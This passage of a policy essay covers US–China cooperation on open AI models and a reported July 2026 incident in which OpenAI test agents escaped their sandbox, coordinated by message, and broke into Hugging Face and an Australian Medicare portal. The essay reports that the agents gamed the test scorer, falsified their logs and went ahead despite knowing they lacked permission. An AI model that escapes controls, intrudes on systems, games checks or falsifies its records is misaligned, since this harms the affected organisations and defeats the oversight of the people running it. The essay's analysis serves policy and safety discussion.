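The fentanyl case is encouraging in one respect, because it shows that Beijing can control private firms when it wants to. Moonshot and DeepSeek are far easier to find than a small chemical exporter, and Beijing could probably stop them from publishing weights within days. But cutting the supply of a drug eventually empties the market because people use up what is left. Model files don't get used up, so a ban on new open models would leave the old ones in circulation, and users who wanted something newer would turn to developers in other countries. Governments should therefore judge a promise to police AI by the number of successful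 attacks rather than the number of withdrawn models, which could look misleadingly good, as the figures for direct fentanyl shipments did.

### Working together on open models

Loke and Casper think open models are an unusually good subject for American and Chinese cooperation because anyone can inspect published weights. Both countries have already begun work separately. China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a government-linked think tank has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. The American centre CAISI tests Chinese models. Loke and Casper want a joint working group to turn this work into shared standards for high-risk open models, and perhaps later into limits on their capabilities.

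If Chinese and American laboratories ran the same test on Kimi K3 and got different results, they could find out why, which is rarely possible with secret weapons. Tests after publication come too late to keep a model from attackers, but hospitals and software companies can use the results to decide what to repair first. Testing before publication could do more, but it would require the developer's cooperation, and the model would not yet be open to the easy inspection that Loke and Casper value.

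MacCarthy and Schonander support technical exchanges on making open models safer but warn against using the talks to press China to restrict such models. Almost all of China's models are open, and Chinese developers rely on that openness to spread their technology at home and abroad. Beijing would see the pressure as a hidden attempt to hold back its industry.

The United States gave Beijing grounds for that suspicion in the summer of 2026. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials accused it of training the model on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. According to Just Security, they floated restrictions including a national emergency declaration and a ban on Chinese models in government systems. In a letter, 179 AI companies urged them not to restrict Chinese open models. Loke and Casper admit that either government may be tempted to use safety standards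 as a weapon.

Just Security proposes that all models, American and Chinese, pass the same tests before they enter the market, ideally under a neutral international agency. China could hardly object to testing in principle, since it already requires developers to submit models for review before offering them to the Chinese public. But that review concerns political content, and China might still refuse to let foreigners decide whether its models are safe enough to sell.

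The two governments would do better to begin with DNA screening, preserved logs and warnings about software flaws. None of these would require a Chinese company to give up a model, and they would do more against terrorists and criminals than the "protocol" Bessent announced in May to keep models from them. Joint testing could follow, and companies would decide what to do about the results. Moonshot weakened the ability of K3's successor to write attack code even though no government required it to, so at least one developer might use a shared test voluntarily.

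## When no one chose the use: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents and had given them a different task. If a government had promised not to use AI for attacks and then run the same test, it would not have broken its promise, because no person chose the attack.

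### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test made up of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had solved 198 of these tasks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, cut off from the internet.

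On 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login details left exposed online, and hundreds of agents joined the attack the next day. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into an application at another cloud company, Modal.

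Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July, and by then the agents had also taken control of part of its research network. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the login details its agents had used and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI went public on 21 July, ten days after the attack began.

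### Why the agents did it

In its August technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. It mainly blames reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Many of the agents faced tasks that may have had no solution, and they tried riskier and riskier methods instead of stopping.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had needed only hours to work out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

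Neither account describes any hostility towards Hugging Face. One of its employees, who helped write the company's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". But many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. A few refused to take part. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then took it as permission when a second agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline.

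The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which supplied the records and could remove confidential information from their report. They say they noted any other removal that mattered to their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, although agents had been leaving each other messages since May. The finding about motive also depends on what the agents wrote while they worked, which may not fully explain their behaviour. But the researchers found the same reason in many agents' records, and OpenAI is unlikely to have invented an explanation that embarrasses it.

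### The Medicare files

Another OpenAI agent had already entered an Australian government website on 18 June. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent tried a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the block and opened non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI says that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that there is no evidence it reached patients' records.

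On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, published a notice about the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had yet told the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had entered a government system five weeks earlier. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August, while searching its records for other misbehaviour, and informed the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. It wrote to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

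The harm was minor, but the Australian example is closer to what a Chinese–American agreement would have to address, because the agent crossed a border and entered a government's system. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's network, Washington could not have used the new incident channel to explain, because it would not have known what had happened either.

### Which promise did this break?

If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the attack would not have broken the 2024 statement, which concerns nuclear weapons, or the rule that Scott Bessent described after Shenzhen, which concerns military operations. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking seems more relevant, since the agents copied private code, but it only bound governments not to conduct or "knowingly support" such theft for commercial advantage. The American government did not know about the attack, and the agents were trying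 to get a better test score. The UN norm on cyberattacks also covers only what a state "knowingly" allows on its territory.

Tighter wording would not solve this, because a promise about use works by influencing a decision. A president considering an attack remembers the promise, or the penalty for breaking it, and may decide not to attack. OpenAI had nothing to gain from breaking into Hugging Face, so by the inequality used earlier for poison gas, even a tiny penalty should have deterred it. The attack happened anyway because nobody at OpenAI was weighing the gain against the loss.

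A promise between two governments can affect an AI system only through the people who train it, instruct it and decide what it can access. One could argue that the agents in this attack made the decision, since they discussed whether it was allowed and some of them refused. Even so, Washington could not have punished them or reasoned with them, and most went ahead despite recognising that they had no permission.

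But people at OpenAI did make decisions about precautions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In late May, a team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advised it did not need to stop. OpenAI had software that checks agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

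This is evidence of carelessness rather than of a decision to attack, and a rule can address carelessness. For example, the sample clause on hospitals and power grids requires government agencies to take reasonable precautions with AI systems that might foreseeably enter a forbidden network. An agency that had restarted its tests after the warnings of May and June would have struggled to call the attack unforeseeable. But OpenAI is a private company, so each government would also have to promise to impose such precautions on its own developers.

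Australia is considering a similar change to its law. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law when it accessed the Medicare data, but this is disputed. The deputy prime minister said in September that the incident raised questions about whether somebody had broken the law, and Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports the stronger view that the company should face charges. The police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

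In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one that asks the government to consider making AI companies report misaligned behaviour within a fixed time. The review also proposed options for a new offence of failing to prevent such an incident. Prosecutors would have to show what the company neglected to do, but not that anyone had wanted the break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary.

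Such duties, like reports to the incident channel, would work less well for open models, because someone who gives a downloaded model a badly designed task at home may never notice that it has attacked a company. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its own agents soon.

### Limiting what a faulty system can touch

Rules on use can also limit delegation, meaning what people allow an AI system to control. Two governments could promise to keep AI systems away from nuclear launch systems and power grid controls, or to let agents use the open internet only under supervision. Such a rule limits the damage from a faulty system whether or not anyone intended harm. Governments can also enforce it after a model is public, because it applies to whoever owns the dangerous equipment. Few companies run a country's power grids, and the government already licenses and inspects them.

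The attack on Hugging Face shows how such a rule can fail. OpenAI had decided that these agents should not reach the internet, but it enforced the decision with software, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in that software. The two-key launch circuit described earlier is safer because no program can close it. Such physical separation is possible for a few dangerous machines, but it would make most agents useless, since people want them to search websites, send messages and work with other companies' systems.

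A power company's control room illustrates what limits on delegation can and cannot do. Suppose that an AI system gives 10,000 instructions a year about which lines to switch on or off. Its training rewarded it for saving money, and it has learned to ignore some risks, so one in 1,000 of its instructions is dangerous. If the system controls the switches, it will take ten dangerous actions a year. If each one blacked out all 50 districts of a region, there would be 500 district blackouts a year.

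The government now forbids the system to operate the switches, so an engineer has to approve each instruction. If the engineer accepts bad advice as often as the students did in the automation experiment described earlier, about 65 percent of the time, six or seven dangerous actions will still go ahead, causing about 325 district blackouts. If the company also installs equipment that physically prevents any single instruction from cutting off more than one district, the total drops to six or seven blackouts.

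In this example, the limit on what the system can reach does far more good than the approval. But one instruction in 1,000 is still dangerous, so if the company relies on the system for twice as many decisions, it will get twice as many dangerous instructions. The engineer may also use the system to decide when to repair a line or how much spare power to keep ready, and the limit on the switches would not protect the region from bad advice on those decisions.

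The engineer would do even worse if the system also controlled what appeared on the screen. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had learned to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. About 7 percent of the records the researchers evaluated contained such falsifications, all of them small trials aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people. An engineer whose readings passed through such a system could check every instruction carefully and still approve the dangerous ones. A rule on delegation should therefore also require meters that the AI system cannot alter.

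How a company runs a model can somewhat change how the model behaves. In tests after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make its model more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during ExploitGym. Only OpenAI has reported this result, and the result does not show that the model would behave as well on other tasks. Governments could require companies to use such measures, but someone who runs an open model can leave them out.

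### AI that does AI research

AI research is the use of AI that bears most directly on misalignment. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during training that contributed to the model behind the attack. Its staff could study this afterwards and try to correct it. If AI systems designed and trained the next model with little supervision, they might pass on such faults or introduce new ones, and people would have less time to find them.

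A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories argue that automated research could improve AI faster than people learn to understand or control it, and that society may need more time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone. Their only request, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

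The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the letter as a request for the ability to slow down, and notes that the signatories disagree with each other. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its vague wording helped attract signatories as different as Anthropic's chief executive and researchers at rival companies, but it does not specify what the tools for slowing down would be or when anyone should use them.

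The two governments could use such tools to enforce a limit on AI research by AI. This would nominally be a use-based commitment, because it restricts what AI may do. A narrow version might require a person to approve every large training run. That would be a small burden, but the person might know about the plan only from an AI system's description of it. A broad version might forbid AI systems to work on making AI more capable. It would have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary programming, which engineers already do with AI's help and which is much of the work of building a model.

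The broad version would be close to a capability limit. A government can keep its promise about nuclear launches without changing its AI models, but if it gives up automated research, its models next year will be weaker than they could have been. It would therefore worry much more about its rival cheating, and would want proof. Inspectors would have to examine the work of both countries' AI laboratories, which is the kind of intrusion that promises about use are meant to avoid.

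### Could others carry on with open models?

People could still use open models for AI research after the two governments had restricted such research. A downloaded model can read papers, propose experiments and write code on a computer that no inspector knows about. Testing the ideas and training a large model take far more computing power than running the open model, which does not supply that power.

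Suppose a company with a large data centre needs six months of thinking and programming to develop a new model, and six months of computing for the experiments and the training. AI systems that do the thinking and programming ten times faster would cut the total from 12 months to 6.6. A group with the same AI systems but a tenth of the chips would need 60 months for the computing alone. It could still find ways to train models with less computing and publish them for everyone to use, but it would not overtake a large company that had slowed down for a year.

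A limit might therefore hold for some time if it covered everyone with a large data centre. Moonshot and DeepSeek have strong models and access to the computing power to train more, so an American limit that China did not share would mainly help them catch up. Even a limit that both countries enforced would have to cover large data centres elsewhere, and it would weaken if chips became cheaper or researchers found ways to use fewer of them.

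AI companies can show some restraint even while competing. After the attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models without waiting for its rivals, and on 26 August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. A company may stop for a few weeks to repair its own security, but stopping for a year while its competitors continue would do it much more harm. The tools requested in the letter could make it unnecessary for a company to stop alone.

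### The case for limiting development

Many people who worry about misalignment think that governments should restrict the building of AI systems, not just their use. A 2025 open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In September 2026 the lawmakers behind three American state laws on AI safety called on AI companies to coordinate. They wrote that joint efforts to pace development are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

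The attack on Hugging Face supports them in one important respect. Limits on delegation work only if people can keep an AI system away from dangerous things, and this gets harder as the systems get better at finding flaws. OpenAI's agents got past controls that might have stopped a weaker model. More capable agents may also hide their actions well enough that nobody discovers the break-in. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says there may not be another.

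There is also a case for waiting, because better security and monitoring might have prevented this attack without any limit on what OpenAI could build. OpenAI had ignored warnings and was running an unreleased model with safeguards switched off. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the agents' training had failed as much as the company's security. If that is right, better security would have contained these agents without making them safe to trust with something else.

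Neither government, however, is offering to limit development. Trump ruled out even a safety framework before the September summit, and Xi has called for human control without proposing to restrict what Chinese companies build. Promises about use are what Washington and Beijing might currently sign, but this doesn't show that such promises are enough to deal with misalignment.

The request in "Pacing the Frontier" is more modest than a limit and may be easier to accept. Researchers from both countries could work on ways to detect large training runs, or to check that people still supervise AI research, without either government agreeing to slow down. Both governments might refuse even this, because such tools would make a later limit easier to demand. But if a worse accident changed their minds, they would need a way to check each other's data centres, and developing one could take years.
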